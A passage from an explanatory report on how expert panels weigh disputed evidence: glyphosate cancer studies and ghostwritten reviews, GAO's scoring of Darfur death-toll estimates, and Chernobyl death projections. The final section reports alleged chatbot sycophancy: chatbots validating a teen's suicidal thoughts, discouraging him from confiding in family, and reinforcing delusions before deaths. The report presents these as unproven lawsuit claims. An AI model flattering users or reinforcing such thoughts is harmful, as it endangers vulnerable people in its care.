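That objection lost much of its force in 2018, when Gabriella Andreotti and colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute published results with over a decade of extra follow-up. Among 54,251 participants, 575 had developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The heaviest glyphosate users had 0.87 times the lymphoma risk of people who had never used it (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.20). They had 2.44 times the risk of acute myeloid leukaemia, but the interval was wide (0.94 to 6.32). Over a third of participants had not completed the follow-up questionnaire,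 so the researchers had to estimate their later pesticide use, and errors in such estimates tend to hide a real effect.

In *Exposure to Glyphosate-Based Herbicides and Risk for Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma* (2019), Zhang, Rana and colleagues combined the new results with five case-control studies. They used the most heavily exposed group from each study where they could, reasoning that a real effect should be clearest there. The combined relative risk was 1.41 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.75).

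The meta-analysis used a result from the Agricultural Health Study that ignores exposure in the last 20 years, because lymphoma may take a long time to develop. That result was a relative risk of 1.12, compared with 0.87 when recent exposure is included. Using 0.87 would lower the combined estimate to roughly 1.25, with a confidence interval that starts almost exactly at 1. The five case-control studies alone give about 1.84. The combined estimate is thus an average of two kinds of study that disagree, and a panel would do better to report both results and explain which it trusts more.

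If the 41% increase were real and entirely due to glyphosate, a heavy user's lifetime chance of non-Hodgkin lymphoma would rise from about 2% to a little under 3%. People who eat traces of glyphosate in cereal have far less exposure, and these studies don't estimate their risk.

Three of the five scientists who wrote the meta-analysis had served on the panel that the EPA convened in December 2016 to review its draft. Members of that panel had also disagreed about whether there was suggestive evidence of a link with lymphoma.

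### The effect of a ghostwritten review

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, who concluded that Roundup did not pose a health risk to humans. Regulators and researchers cited it for years. In 2017 lawyers suing Monsanto released an internal email from 2015 in which William Heydens, a Monsanto scientist, suggested that the company write a new paper for outside experts to edit and sign. Heydens recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way. Monsanto denied ghostwriting the review.

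The journal retracted the review in November 2025. Its editor cited the review's reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies and doubts about who had written it. The EPA says the retraction does not affect its assessment because the agency does not rely directly on review articles. It uses them to find relevant studies, which it then evaluates itself.

That policy is sound and limits the damage. The retraction did not show that the underlying animal studies were false. But a review also influences which studies assessors look up and which results they treat as anomalies, and checking the individual studies doesn't fully undo this. A panel that counts such a review as an independent opinion also counts the company's view twice.

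The problem affected more than one paper. *A review of the carcinogenic potential of glyphosate* (2016) presented the conclusions of four "independent expert panels" that disputed IARC's verdict. Monsanto had paid for the work, and in 2018 the journal issued a correction because the original disclosures had understated the company's involvement. Heydens also commented on a draft of Chang and Delzell's meta-analysis, but its result is reassuring because it matched IARC's.

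In 2015, the campaign group PAN Europe complained in *EFSA's (un-)scientific opinion* that EFSA had copied the work of Germany's risk institute and the companies' dossier. A plagiarism analysis for members of the European Parliament later found that about half the text in the German chapters on published health studies came from the companies' application. The institute replied that assessors normally keep an applicant's wording where they agree with it. Even so, readers could not tell which sentences were the institute's own judgments.

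### The re-evaluation since 2022

The EPA repeated its conclusion in 2017 and relied on it in an interim decision in 2020. *The carcinogenic classification of glyphosate faces new pressure* (2026) recounts how the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged that decision in court. In June 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the part on human health. The judges found that the EPA had departed from its own cancer guidelines, and that "not likely" was inconsistent with its admission that it could not reach a conclusion about lymphoma. The EPA withdrew the decision that September but maintains that this does not make its scientific finding wrong.

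In August, EPA (2026) published a list of studies for comment and promised a new risk assessment by the end of 2026, though Interia's *Niepokojące ustalenia w sprawie glifosatu. Znaleźli związek z rakiem krwi* reports that the agency now expects to finish early in 2027. According to National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026), the assessment will cover commercial products and exposure at work. It should therefore be easier to compare with IARC's assessment than EPA's last one was.

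European regulators are also reassessing glyphosate because of a 2025 experiment on 1,020 rats by Italy's Ramazzini Institute. The researchers reported tumours in several organs, some in rats that received only the EU's acceptable daily intake, according to G4Food's *Glifosatul, din nou în centrul controversei*. German assessors objected that some tumours did not clearly increase with dose. The European Chemicals Agency, which now handles the EU's hazard classification, decided in November 2026 that the research did not justify calling glyphosate a carcinogen. EFSA is due to report on the risk by July 2027, according to FarmingUK's *Farmers handed glyphosate reprieve as future use hangs in balance* (2026).

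Also in November, scientists at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) released reviews of the human and animal studies. They found a positive association between glyphosate and blood cancers in people, and tumours in several organs across six mouse and nine rat studies. They concluded that it "may be a human carcinogen", but that the effects were generally small and did not appear in every study, as Truthout's *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* reports.

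In *The NIH Glyphosate Report*, the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux used the review's data to argue that the association between glyphosate and cancer in humans is probably spurious. Farmers who spray glyphosate often handle other pesticides. In the three studies of farmers that adjusted for this, the combined relative risk was 1.04, compared with 1.90 in the two that did not. We would expect this difference if other chemicals caused the excess risk, but there are only five studies, and the Agricultural Health Study probably carries most of the weight in the lower figure.

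The NIEHS team had planned to rate the strength of the human and animal evidence. NIEHS's *Protocol Development* states that the team dropped this step when it decided to write journal articles instead. The EPA will therefore receive a new review of the evidence from government scientists, but no official ratings to compare with IARC's "limited" and "sufficient".

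## How a US panel scored six estimates of the death toll in Darfur

The agencies that disagreed about glyphosate each assessed the evidence for themselves. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, instead recruited outside experts to score rival estimates of deaths in Darfur.

War broke out in Darfur, in western Sudan, in early 2003, when rebels attacked government posts. The government armed Arab militias, which burned villages and killed civilians. About 1.85 million people fled to camps within Darfur and 220,000 to neighbouring Chad. Some people died in the attacks and others later of hunger or disease. By early 2006, published estimates of the death toll ranged from 45,000 to almost 400,000. Gaps like this are common in wars. *Mortality in Darfur* (Degomme, 2011) cites estimates of 65,000 to 650,000 deaths for Iraq and 200,000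 to 5 million for the Democratic Republic of Congo.

### The panel

The US National Academy of Sciences proposed experts for the panel, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) approved the final list. Twelve experts met in Washington on 7 April 2006, and two more joined by phone for part of the day, according to GAO's *Darfur Crisis* (2006). They included epidemiologists, demographers, statisticians and directors of aid programmes. All signed a form certifying that they had no conflicts of interest, though some had had professional contact with people who had produced the estimates, which is hard to avoid in such a small field. One of the experts, Francesco Checchi, had co-written a survey for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières that most of the estimates used.

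GAO's staff interviewed the authors, tried to reproduce their calculations, and sent the experts the results before the meeting. Only the State Department, which had produced one of the six estimates, declined to be interviewed.

### From a survey to a death toll

All six estimates began with surveys. Interviewers ask a sample of households how many members died in recent months, and researchers convert the answers into deaths per 10,000 people per day. They then apply that rate to a larger population and often a longer period. Many also subtract a baseline, the rate at which people would have died without the crisis. The remainder is called excess deaths:

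excess deaths = (survey rate − baseline rate) × population × days

In the summer of 2004, the World Health Organization (WHO) found a death rate of 1.5 per 10,000 people per day among displaced people in North Darfur. In a population of one million, that rate would mean 27,000 deaths over 180 days. To estimate how many people would have died anyway, the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED), a Belgian institute, used a baseline rate of 0.3, the average for Sudan. That would account for 5,400 of the deaths, leaving an excess of 21,600. The State Department used 0.5, a figure for sub-Saharan Africa, which would reduce the excess to 18,000.

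The baseline matters more when death rates are closer to normal. If the survey rate were 0.8, raising the baseline from 0.3 to 0.5 would cut the excess by 40%, from 9,000 to 5,400. In CRED's two estimates, the same change lowers the excess by about 9% for the period that includes the worst of the violence and by about 35% for a calmer period in 2005. The panel's experts proposed baselines of up to 0.75, which would reduce the excess for the calmer period from 23,658 to about 4,800.

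Two experts objected to subtracting any baseline, because they held the perpetrators of genocide responsible for all the deaths that resulted. About half the panel disagreed. A panel can accommodate both views by publishing total and excess deaths side by side, as long as readers don't confuse them. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* gives 612,600 total deaths over two and a half years, but 71,100 excess deaths on one of its two baselines.

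### Six estimates of different quantities

Three of the estimates came from organisations. The other three came from Jan Coebergh, a doctor who had worked in Darfur; the sociologist John Hagan and two colleagues; and Eric Reeves, a professor of English who researches and campaigns on Sudan. CRED published its estimate in two parts.

| Estimate | Deaths | Population | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
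| WHO | 45,000–80,000 total; 35,000–70,000 excess | Displaced people in camps in Darfur | March–September 2004 (7 months) | Mainly WHO's 2004 survey |
| State Department | 98,000–181,000 total; 63,000–146,000 excess | People affected in Darfur, and refugees in Chad | March 2003–January 2005 (23 months) | Surveys, adjusted using reports of attacks, satellite data and other information |
| CRED, first part | 134,000 total; 118,142 excess | People affected in Darfur, and refugees in Chad | September 2003–January 2005 (17 months) | About 20 surveys, with rates that vary by time and region |
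| CRED, second part | 36,237 total; 23,658 excess | People affected in Darfur | February–June 2005 (5 months) | Mainly WHO's 2005 survey |
| Coebergh | 218,449, 253,573 or 306,130 excess | People affected in Darfur, and refugees in Chad | April 2003–December 2004 (21 months) | Refugee interviews, and WHO and MSF surveys |
| Hagan and colleagues | 396,563 total | Displaced people in Darfur, and refugees in Chad | February 2003–March 2005 (26 months) | Refugee interviews for violent deaths, WHO's 2004 survey for the rest |
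| Reeves | Over 370,000 excess | People affected in Darfur, and refugees in Chad | February 2003–August 2005 (31 months) | Refugee interviews for violent deaths, WHO surveys and other sources for the rest |

Hagan's total is nearly nine times WHO's lower figure, but it covers almost four times as many months. It works out to about 15,300 deaths a month, compared with 6,400 to 11,400 for WHO. Most of the gap comes from the longer period, and some of the rest arises because WHO counted only people in camps.

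The gap between Hagan's estimate and the State Department's is harder to explain because they cover similar periods and populations, yet Hagan's total is 2.2 to 4 times as high. The estimates differ mainly in how many violent deaths they count.

Hagan, Coebergh and Reeves all relied on interviews that a team working for the State Department conducted with 1,136 refugees in Chad in the summer of 2004. Of them, 61% had seen a family member killed. The team wanted to document crimes, not to measure a death rate, and people who escaped to Chad may have experienced more violence than those who stayed in Darfur.

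### How the experts scored them

After the meeting, each of the 12 experts answered a questionnaire by email. For most questions, they chose one of five answers on a scale such as "definitely yes" to "definitely no", or said they could not judge. GAO published the counts but did not combine them, unlike IARC, which has rules for turning separate ratings into a verdict. The table shows how many experts chose one of the two most favourable answers. The last column also counts those who chose "moderate" confidence.

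| Estimate | Sound data | Appropriate extrapolation | Reasonable assumptions | Limitations described | Objectivity | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 9 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| State Department | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| WHO | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Coebergh | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hagan and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reeves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

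The panel scored CRED's estimate highest, mainly because CRED's researchers had used many surveys, checked their quality, and let death rates vary over time and between regions. But only two experts had high confidence in the estimate. Some questioned its assumption that the rate of nonviolent deaths stayed steady for much of 2004.

CRED's way of adding violent deaths was also fragile, as its formula shows:

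total death rate = non-violent rate / (1 − share of deaths due to violence)

CRED put the non-violent death rate at 1.1 for most of the period. If violence caused half of all deaths, the total rate would be 2.2. But MSF found that violence caused 68% to 93% of deaths in parts of West Darfur before people reached the camps, and those shares would give total rates of 3.4 and 15.7. A modest error in the share can therefore greatly change the estimated toll for the most violent months, when data were scarcest.

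The experts mainly criticized the three highest estimates for extrapolating too far from a few data points. Changing one or two assumptions could move the total from 100,000 to 500,000. Coebergh and Hagan had also treated all the deaths in WHO's survey as non-violent, although violence or injury accounted for 10% to 21% of them.

A later calculation of the same kind, in *Quantifying Genocide* (Reeves, 2010), shows how much can depend on one assumption. In a 2009 survey, refugees in Chad reported about 229 killings of immediate relatives for every 100 people interviewed. Reeves assumed ten people per family, which implies 57,250 violent deaths among the families of 250,000 refugees. Assuming five people per family would double that figure, and assuming 15 would reduce it to about 38,000. To estimate deaths among people still in Darfur, Reeves divided the refugees' death rate by five for one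 period and by ten for the next, but acknowledged that these factors had no purely statistical justification.

The scores for objectivity deserve less weight, because an advocate can still produce an accurate estimate. The experts thought the three highest estimates read more like advocacy or journalism than analysis, and Coebergh had told GAO that his was a political statement. The experts also knew who had written each estimate and what it concluded, so a total they found implausible could have lowered their opinion of the method. GAO could have checked for this by asking some experts to score the methods without seeing the names or totals.

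### The authors' objections

CRED's researchers agreed with the evaluation, and Coebergh had no major comments. David Nabarro, who had presented WHO's estimate, objected to including it because it was only a rough figure for planning relief in the camps.

Hagan complained that CRED and the State Department had scored well without publishing enough about their data and methods. GAO's attempts to reproduce the estimates supported his complaint. Its staff could not reproduce the State Department's estimate from what the department had published, and could reproduce CRED's first estimate only to some degree, after its authors had supplied a lot more information. They reproduced Hagan's whole estimate from public documents, but this did not show that its assumptions were realistic.

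Hagan also wanted the panel to consider a newer estimate, made with Alberto Palloni, of 170,000 to 255,000 deaths over 31 months. GAO refused because the final version came out in September 2006, five months after the meeting. The new range was far below Hagan's earlier 396,563, and its lower end matched the sum of CRED's two totals. Hagan and Palloni had left out the refugee interviews, which suggests that the panel was right to worry about using those interviews. But they regarded their result as a minimum, according to Scientific American's *Darfur Dead Much Higher than Commonly Reported*.

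Reeves defended the interviews as a critical source on the early violence, for which there was little other information. In *How Many Deaths in Darfur?* (2007), he argued that ignoring them might give "greater methodological hygiene" but would greatly understate violent deaths. GAO replied that other authors had found different ways to estimate these deaths. Reeves also quoted Checchi, a panel member, as saying that a later, even higher estimate of Reeves's was legitimate as a high-end count. GAO's questionnaire had no way to record that an estimate might be a poor best guess but a useful upper limit.

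The State Department accepted GAO's recommendations. It said that its estimate was an internal assessment, later declassified, and that it had given CRED its source documentation. CRED's researchers said the department had given them only the published description of its method, without the sources of its data.

### The 2010 estimate

Degomme and Guha-Sapir, who had worked on CRED's estimates, later extended them to the end of 2008. *Patterns of mortality rates in Darfur conflict* (Degomme and Guha-Sapir, 2010) analysed 63 surveys and modelled how death rates varied with place, period and the share of displaced people. It estimated 298,271 excess deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 178,258 to 461,520. According to African Arguments' *Darfur* (2010), violence accounted for 62,305 of these, and a higher baseline death rate would lower the total to 210,607.

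The new total covers more than five years, while Reeves's 370,000 covered 31 months, so it supports the panel's ranking even though it looks closer to Reeves's estimate than to CRED's earlier figures. The support is weak because the new total also comes from CRED and relies on the same kind of data.

Reeves objected that no survey covered the first months of the war, which Degomme and Guha-Sapir acknowledged. For February to August 2003, they used a range of 1,000 to 4,500 deaths, which they attributed to the State Department. That seems low, because they estimated that 200,000 people were affected by the end of August. At the rates MSF found in West Darfur before people reached the camps, a population that size would suffer between 7,000 and 11,400 deaths in two months. But MSF's surveys covered no deaths before late 2003, and nobody knows whether rates were that high earlier.

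The breakdown by cause was probably more useful to aid agencies than the total. Between July 2006 and September 2007, violent deaths continued to fall but deaths from diarrhoea rose. Degomme suggests that the increase was partly because the number of aid workers had dropped by 18% while the number of people needing help had grown.

### A ranking without a number

GAO also asked the experts whether each figure was too high, too low or about right, and ten of them gave usable answers for most of the figures. All ten thought Hagan's and Reeves's figures were too high, and nine thought the lower end of the State Department's range was too low. Six considered CRED's 134,000 too low, even though they trusted its method most. It may have been too low because surveyors mostly worked in camps that received aid, where fewer people were dying. African Arguments' *Deaths in Darfur* takes the opposite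 view, that CRED's researchers made pessimistic assumptions at every stage because the figures had become so political.

Four experts rated the State Department's upper figure of 181,000 "too high", four "about right" and two "too low". The median answer was therefore "about right", which comes close to giving a number, but the experts never gave estimates of their own. An expert elicitation would have asked each of them for a best estimate and a range, for one population and one period. Congress would then have had a central figure and a measure of how far the experts disagreed, although the gaps in the surveys would still have affected that figure.

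Without an agreed figure, the public argument continued. The Save Darfur Coalition ran advertisements in Britain that put the toll at 400,000. Hagan and Rymond-Richmond recount in *The Disturbing Case of the British Advertising Standards Authority* that a London group acting for Sudan's government complained. In 2007 the regulator ruled that the advertisement had presented a disputed figure as fact.

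The experts also rated 19 ways to improve future estimates. Eleven of the 12 strongly backed the most popular proposal, that the US government publish enough about its data and methods for outsiders to check its estimates. GAO recommended this to the State Department and later marked the recommendation as implemented. According to GAO, the department has not published a death estimate since.

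## Why projections of Chernobyl deaths ranged from thousands to tens of thousands

Scientists expect most of the deaths from the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in what was then Soviet Ukraine, to be from cancers spread across a continent and most of a century. Doctors can't tell these cancers from others, so interviewers can't count the deaths by asking families, as they did in Darfur. Experts have had to calculate the toll instead, and their estimates range from 4,000 to about 93,000.

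The reactor released radioactive iodine and caesium for about ten days, and the wind spread them across Europe. In 2003, while the public was still arguing about the health effects, eight UN bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine launched the Chernobyl Forum to produce "authoritative consensual statements". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) initiated it and led the environmental work, while WHO led the health work. About 100 experts contributed to the Forum, which announced its findings in September 2005 and issued detailed reports in early 2006.

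### Five death tolls

WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), a joint press release with the IAEA and the UN Development Programme, began by saying that up to 4,000 people could eventually die of radiation from the accident. But *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)* (Fairlie and Sumner, 2006) pointed out that a table in the draft health report behind the press release added up to 8,930 deaths. *TORCH* itself predicted 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide.

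Also in April 2006, a working group at IARC, WHO's cancer agency, published an estimate for Europe. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2006) predicted about 16,000 deaths by 2065, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 6,700 to 38,000. Greenpeace predicted 93,000 deaths, according to the Health Physics Society, an association of radiation-safety specialists.

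All of these are estimates of excess deaths, and all except Greenpeace's come from the same simple model.

### Risk in proportion to dose

Scientists measure radiation dose in sieverts (Sv), a unit that accounts for how harmful each kind of radiation is. A medical CT scan gives about 10 millisieverts (mSv), and natural background radiation gives the average person 2.4 mSv a year.

Under the linear no-threshold model, the risk of cancer is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. Half the dose carries half the risk, and no dose is completely safe. The number of deaths is then

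deaths = number of people × average dose × risk per sievert

The first two terms multiplied together are the collective dose, in person-sieverts. If the risk of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert, the model predicts five deaths from a collective dose of 100 person-sieverts, whether 100 people receive 1 Sv each or 100,000 people receive 1 mSv each.

Most of the evidence for the risk per sievert comes from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, many of whom received far higher doses than people in the path of Chernobyl's fallout. Fairlie and Sumner cite a study of the survivors in which cancer risk appeared to rise in a straight line with dose even below 150 mSv, and a study of nuclear workers that found a small excess risk at an average dose of 19 mSv. They acknowledge that scientists have to extrapolate for doses of a few millisieverts. The main argument for a straight line is that the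 smallest possible dose is a single track of radiation through a single cell, and one track may be enough to start a cancer.

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), a member of the Forum, interprets the evidence more cautiously. Its *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011) accepts that doses above 100 mSv increase cancer, but finds no conclusive evidence that much smaller doses do so in adults. Below 100 mSv, the true curve could be steeper or flatter than the straight line. It could also have a threshold, or small doses could even be beneficial (hormesis).

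### How the choice of population changes the total

The Forum's draft health report broke its prediction down by group. The collective doses here are the product of the two columns before them.

| Group | People | Average dose (mSv) | Collective dose (person-Sv) | Predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup workers, 1986–87 | 200,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 2,200 |
| Evacuees | 135,000 | 10 | 1,350 | 160 |
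| Residents of the most contaminated areas | 270,000 | 50 | 13,500 | 1,600 |
| Residents of other contaminated areas | 6,800,000 | 7 | 47,600 | 4,970 |
| Total | 7,405,000 | 11 | 82,450 | 8,930 |

The first three groups account for 3,960 deaths, the press release's figure. Adding the fourth more than doubles the total, although each person in that group has only about a 1 in 1,400 chance of dying from the radiation.

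The outer boundary of the fourth group is also a matter of choice. Soviet officials called land contaminated if it had more than 37,000 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre, a limit that UNSCEAR describes as arbitrary. Under the linear model, people outside this land still face some risk, though it is slightly lower. Cardis and colleagues included 570 million people in 40 countries. The average dose over 20 years was only 0.5 mSv, about as much as ten or eleven weeks of natural background radiation, but the collective dose was 285,000 person-sieverts.

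### Time span and risk factor

Caesium-137 loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, so people receive doses from it for decades. One estimate put western Europe's collective dose at 68,000 person-sieverts in the first year, which Fairlie and Sumner scale up to about 230,000 for the period to 2056. They complain that official reports use periods of one, 10, 20 or 70 years, sometimes without making the period clear.

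The risk factor is harder to settle. The Japanese survivors received their dose almost at once, and applying their experience directly gives a risk of roughly 10% per sievert. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations many regulators follow, halves this to 5% because animal and cell studies suggest that small doses received slowly do less damage. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences preferred to divide by 1.5, which gives about 6.7%. Fairlie and Sumner multiplied a worldwide collective dose of 600,000 person-sieverts by each factor:

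- 600,000 × 5% = 30,000 deaths
- 600,000 × 6.7% = 40,000 deaths
- 600,000 × 10% = 60,000 deaths

They also cite two studies of people in which slow exposure seemed to be up to 2.5 times more harmful than sudden exposure. If that is right, even the estimate of 60,000 deaths is too low.

The Forum's 8,930 deaths imply a risk factor of about 11%, slightly above the top of Fairlie and Sumner's range, so its low total did not come from assuming that radiation is relatively harmless. With the ICRP's 5%, the Forum would have predicted about 4,100 deaths among all 7.4 million people, almost the same as the headline figure for 600,000 people.

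Totals can also agree by accident. A 1987 US Department of Energy study predicted 28,000 deaths worldwide, close to Fairlie and Sumner's 30,000, but only because it used a higher collective dose (about 930,000) and a lower risk factor (about 3%), and the two differences cancelled out.

### What remains after aligning the estimates

A fair comparison of the estimates requires the same population, period and risk factor. The next table uses the lifetime doses of Europe's residents, excluding cleanup workers' on-site doses. Cardis and colleagues say that people had received about 85% of their dose by 2005, so their 285,000 person-sieverts becomes about 335,000. UNSCEAR expects future exposure to add 25% to its figure of 255,000, which brings it to about 319,000. Excluding the 11% of the dose received outside Europe reduces Fairlie and Sumner's figure to 534,000.

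| Source of collective dose | Person-Sv | Deaths at 5% per Sv | Deaths at 10% per Sv |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR | 319,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues | 335,000 | 17,000 | 34,000 |
| Fairlie and Sumner | 534,000 | 27,000 | 53,000 |

The range from 4,000 to 60,000, a factor of 15, has shrunk to a factor of about 3.3. Roughly half of the remaining gap comes from a disagreement about doses, which later work has narrowed. Fairlie and Sumner based their collective dose on calculations from the 1980s and 1990s. A 2016 update of their report used 400,000 person-sieverts and predicted 40,000 deaths, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Reassessing the Chernobyl death toll*. The other half comes from a dispute over whether to reduce the risk factor for slow exposure, and more measurements around Chernobyl would not resolve it.

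Every figure in the table also depends on the linear model holding at very low doses. Cardis and colleagues give an interval of 6,700 to 38,000, which accounts for errors in the doses and the risk models, but they list the unknown shape of the dose-response curve at very low doses as a further uncertainty. If doses below 30 mSv were harmless and everyone in the Forum's table had received the average dose for their group, the 8,930 projected deaths would fall to 3,800, and nearly all the projected deaths elsewhere in Europe would disappear.

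Greenpeace based its estimate of 93,000 deaths on cancer statistics from Belarus, so it does not belong in this comparison. For 400,000 person-sieverts to cause that many deaths, the risk would have to be about 23% per sievert. Cancer became more common in Belarus, but Cardis and colleagues found that cancer rates had been rising across Europe since before the accident. They attribute the steeper rise in the most contaminated regions mainly to better diagnosis and record-keeping. Attributing such a rise to radiation makes a projection too high.

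### The headline and the agency behind it

The press release's opening sentence did not mention that the 4,000 deaths were among about 600,000 of the most exposed people. That information appeared further down, but news media around the world repeated the opening sentence. Fairlie and Sumner called this use of the data manipulative at the least. A writer for openDemocracy quoted the sentence and said it wasn't true.

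The revised version of *Chernobyl's Legacy*, the Chernobyl Forum's digest of its reports, is more careful. It applies the figure of 4,000 deaths to the 600,000 people, and calls any projection for the 5 million in other contaminated areas "more speculative", though it puts the likely increase in their cancer deaths at less than 1%. The digest puts ordinary cancer deaths among the 600,000 at about 100,000. At the same rate, the 5 million would have over 800,000, so an increase of just under 1% could mean 8,000 more deaths, twice the headline figure.

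Critics blamed the IAEA, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology as well as nuclear safety. In her foreword to Fairlie and Sumner's report, Rebecca Harms, the Green member of the European Parliament who commissioned it, cited a 1959 agreement that requires WHO and the IAEA to consult each other on subjects of shared interest. Fairlie and Sumner wanted WHO to study the rest of Europe independently of the IAEA.

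The conflict of interest is real, but the evidence that it suppressed the science is weak. The choice of headline is more suspicious than the calculations. WHO's cancer agency published its estimate for the whole of Europe in the same month that Fairlie and Sumner asked for one. Fairlie and Sumner took their collective dose of 600,000 person-sieverts from Burton Bennett, who chaired the Chernobyl Forum.

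Other participants besides the IAEA also had an interest. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine were offering benefits to about seven million people as Chernobyl victims, and the press release recommended cutting unnecessary benefits in less contaminated areas. On the other side, Harms's foreword argues against new nuclear plants, and Friends of the Earth Austria commissioned the 2016 update, as Fairlie notes in *Independent Report on Health Effects 30 Years After Chernobyl*.

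In its reply to Greenpeace, the IAEA argued that many such reports try to get accurate results from unsound science, which is impossible. It noted that cleanup workers had not worn devices to measure their doses and that Soviet records were notoriously poor. These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but they also apply to the estimate of 4,000 deaths, since cleanup workers account for more than half of those deaths. They also don't address the objection that the headline left out most of the people exposed.

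The harm done by fear was a better argument for leaving out the larger total. The Forum judged the accident's effect on mental health to be its largest public health problem, and the press release described a "paralyzing fatalism" among people who overestimated the danger from radiation. Announcing tens of thousands of hypothetical deaths could have made that worse. But the agencies could have published the larger total along with the risk to each person, which was a fairly reassuring 1 in 1,400.

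### Deaths that nobody can identify

Some of the people Chernobyl killed can be identified individually. Doctors diagnosed acute radiation syndrome in 134 plant staff and emergency workers, and 28 of them died of it within four months. Few other things cause the same combination of symptoms, so UNSCEAR considers the cause of those deaths essentially certain.

A cancer caused by radiation looks like any other cancer. If radiation from Chernobyl adds 4,000 cancer deaths to the 100,000 that would have happened anyway, each of the 104,000 deaths has, on average, about a 4% chance of being due to the accident. Radiation was therefore probably not the cause of any given death, even though it caused 4,000 of them.

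Researchers can sometimes detect such an effect statistically in a group even when nobody can identify the individuals affected. Thyroid cancer normally affects only two to four in every million children under ten each year. After the accident, many children drank milk containing radioactive iodine. The rate in Belarus rose sharply from about 1990, then fell as children born after 1986 replaced those who had been exposed. By 2005, doctors in the affected regions had reported 6,848 cases among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident. Most patients survive this cancer, and the Forum knew of 15 deaths by 2002.

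Other cancers are so common that deaths caused by the accident are hard to pick out. An extra 4,000 deaths on top of 100,000 is far more than chance would produce, since the random variation in such a total is only about 300. But it is hard to know whether the total without the accident would have been 100,000, rather than 96,000 or 104,000. Smoking, drinking, diet and medical care all changed when the Soviet Union collapsed, and cleanup workers have annual check-ups that find tumours doctors miss in other people.

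Even if researchers knew how many cancer deaths to expect in Europe without the accident, they might not be able to detect the deaths it caused. Cardis and colleagues attribute about 0.01% of Europe's cancer deaths to the radiation, which implies some 160 million cancer deaths in all. The random variation in a total that size is about 13,000, nearly as large as the 16,000 radiation deaths they predict. They conclude that national cancer statistics are unlikely ever to show the effect. The lack of a visible increase would therefore not settle whether the linear model is correct or whether the radiation killed nobody outside the contaminated areas.

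### Whether to publish a number

In the 2011 volume, UNSCEAR said it would not use models to project numbers of deaths or illnesses among people who had received low doses. Its reason was "unacceptable uncertainties in the predictions", according to the UN's information service, UNIS. UNSCEAR considers such projections reliable to within a factor of ten at best. It also worries that the public will see projected deaths as similar to the 28 known ones.

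Lisbeth Gronlund, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, responded to the same uncertainty by suggesting that it may be most appropriate to give only an order of magnitude (*How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?*, 2011). This seems better than giving no figure. Regulators already use the linear model to set limits on small doses, and it is odd to trust it for that purpose but not for estimating the effects of a large release. Readers who find no figure may also assume that the answer is zero, which UNSCEAR does not claim.

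Although UNSCEAR declines to publish a projected death toll, anyone can calculate one by multiplying the collective doses it publishes by a risk of 5% or 10% per sievert.

UNSCEAR's worry about misunderstanding is reasonable, but a panel could address it by breaking down the total by how much each part depends on extrapolation. It could report 28 deaths from acute radiation syndrome, about 4,000 predicted cancer deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people, about 5,000 in the other contaminated areas, and several thousand more in the rest of Europe. It could also warn that the last two figures might be close to zero if very small doses are harmless.

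## What is known about deaths linked to chatbots

Unlike the people who will die of cancer because of Chernobyl, the people whose deaths have been linked to chatbots can be named, and many left long records of their conversations. The dispute is over what caused their deaths.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body, describes these deaths in three ways. In its summary, the panel links sycophantic AI, which agrees with users whether or not they are right, to severe mental health incidents "including documented deaths". It begins its section on child safety by mentioning "documented cases of serious harm including death". Further down, it writes that court cases "allege" that failures to respond properly to suicidal thoughts have led to deaths.

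The summary is accurate if "documented" applies only to the deaths, but calling a death a documented harm also implies that the chatbot caused it. Only the third version makes clear that this is the plaintiffs' claim, and a minister who reads just the summary won't see that version.

The versions also call for different comparisons. To judge whether a sycophantic chatbot caused a death, one would ask whether the person would have died if they had never used it. If the complaint is that the chatbot failed to respond properly, one would ask whether a better chatbot would have saved them. Someone who would have died without using the chatbot, but whom a better one would have saved, counts as a victim only in the second comparison.

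### The lawsuits

Megan Garcia filed one of the first suits in October 2024, after her son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, had let him become deeply attached to one of them and had not responded adequately when he mentioned self-harm. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and four others in January 2026 (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*), so no court will decide whether the chatbots contributed to the harm in those cases.

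Other suits are still open. The table draws on a summary by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson (2026), which brought the first four groups of cases, and on press reports of the last two. The allegations are unproven.

| Deaths | Chatbot | Main allegation | Filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16, in April 2025 | ChatGPT | It validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family | August 2025 |
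| Suzanne Adams, 83, and her son, in August 2025 | ChatGPT | It reinforced the son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself | December 2025 |
| Jonathan Gavalas, 36, in October 2025 | Google's Gemini | It drew him into a delusional world | March 2026 |
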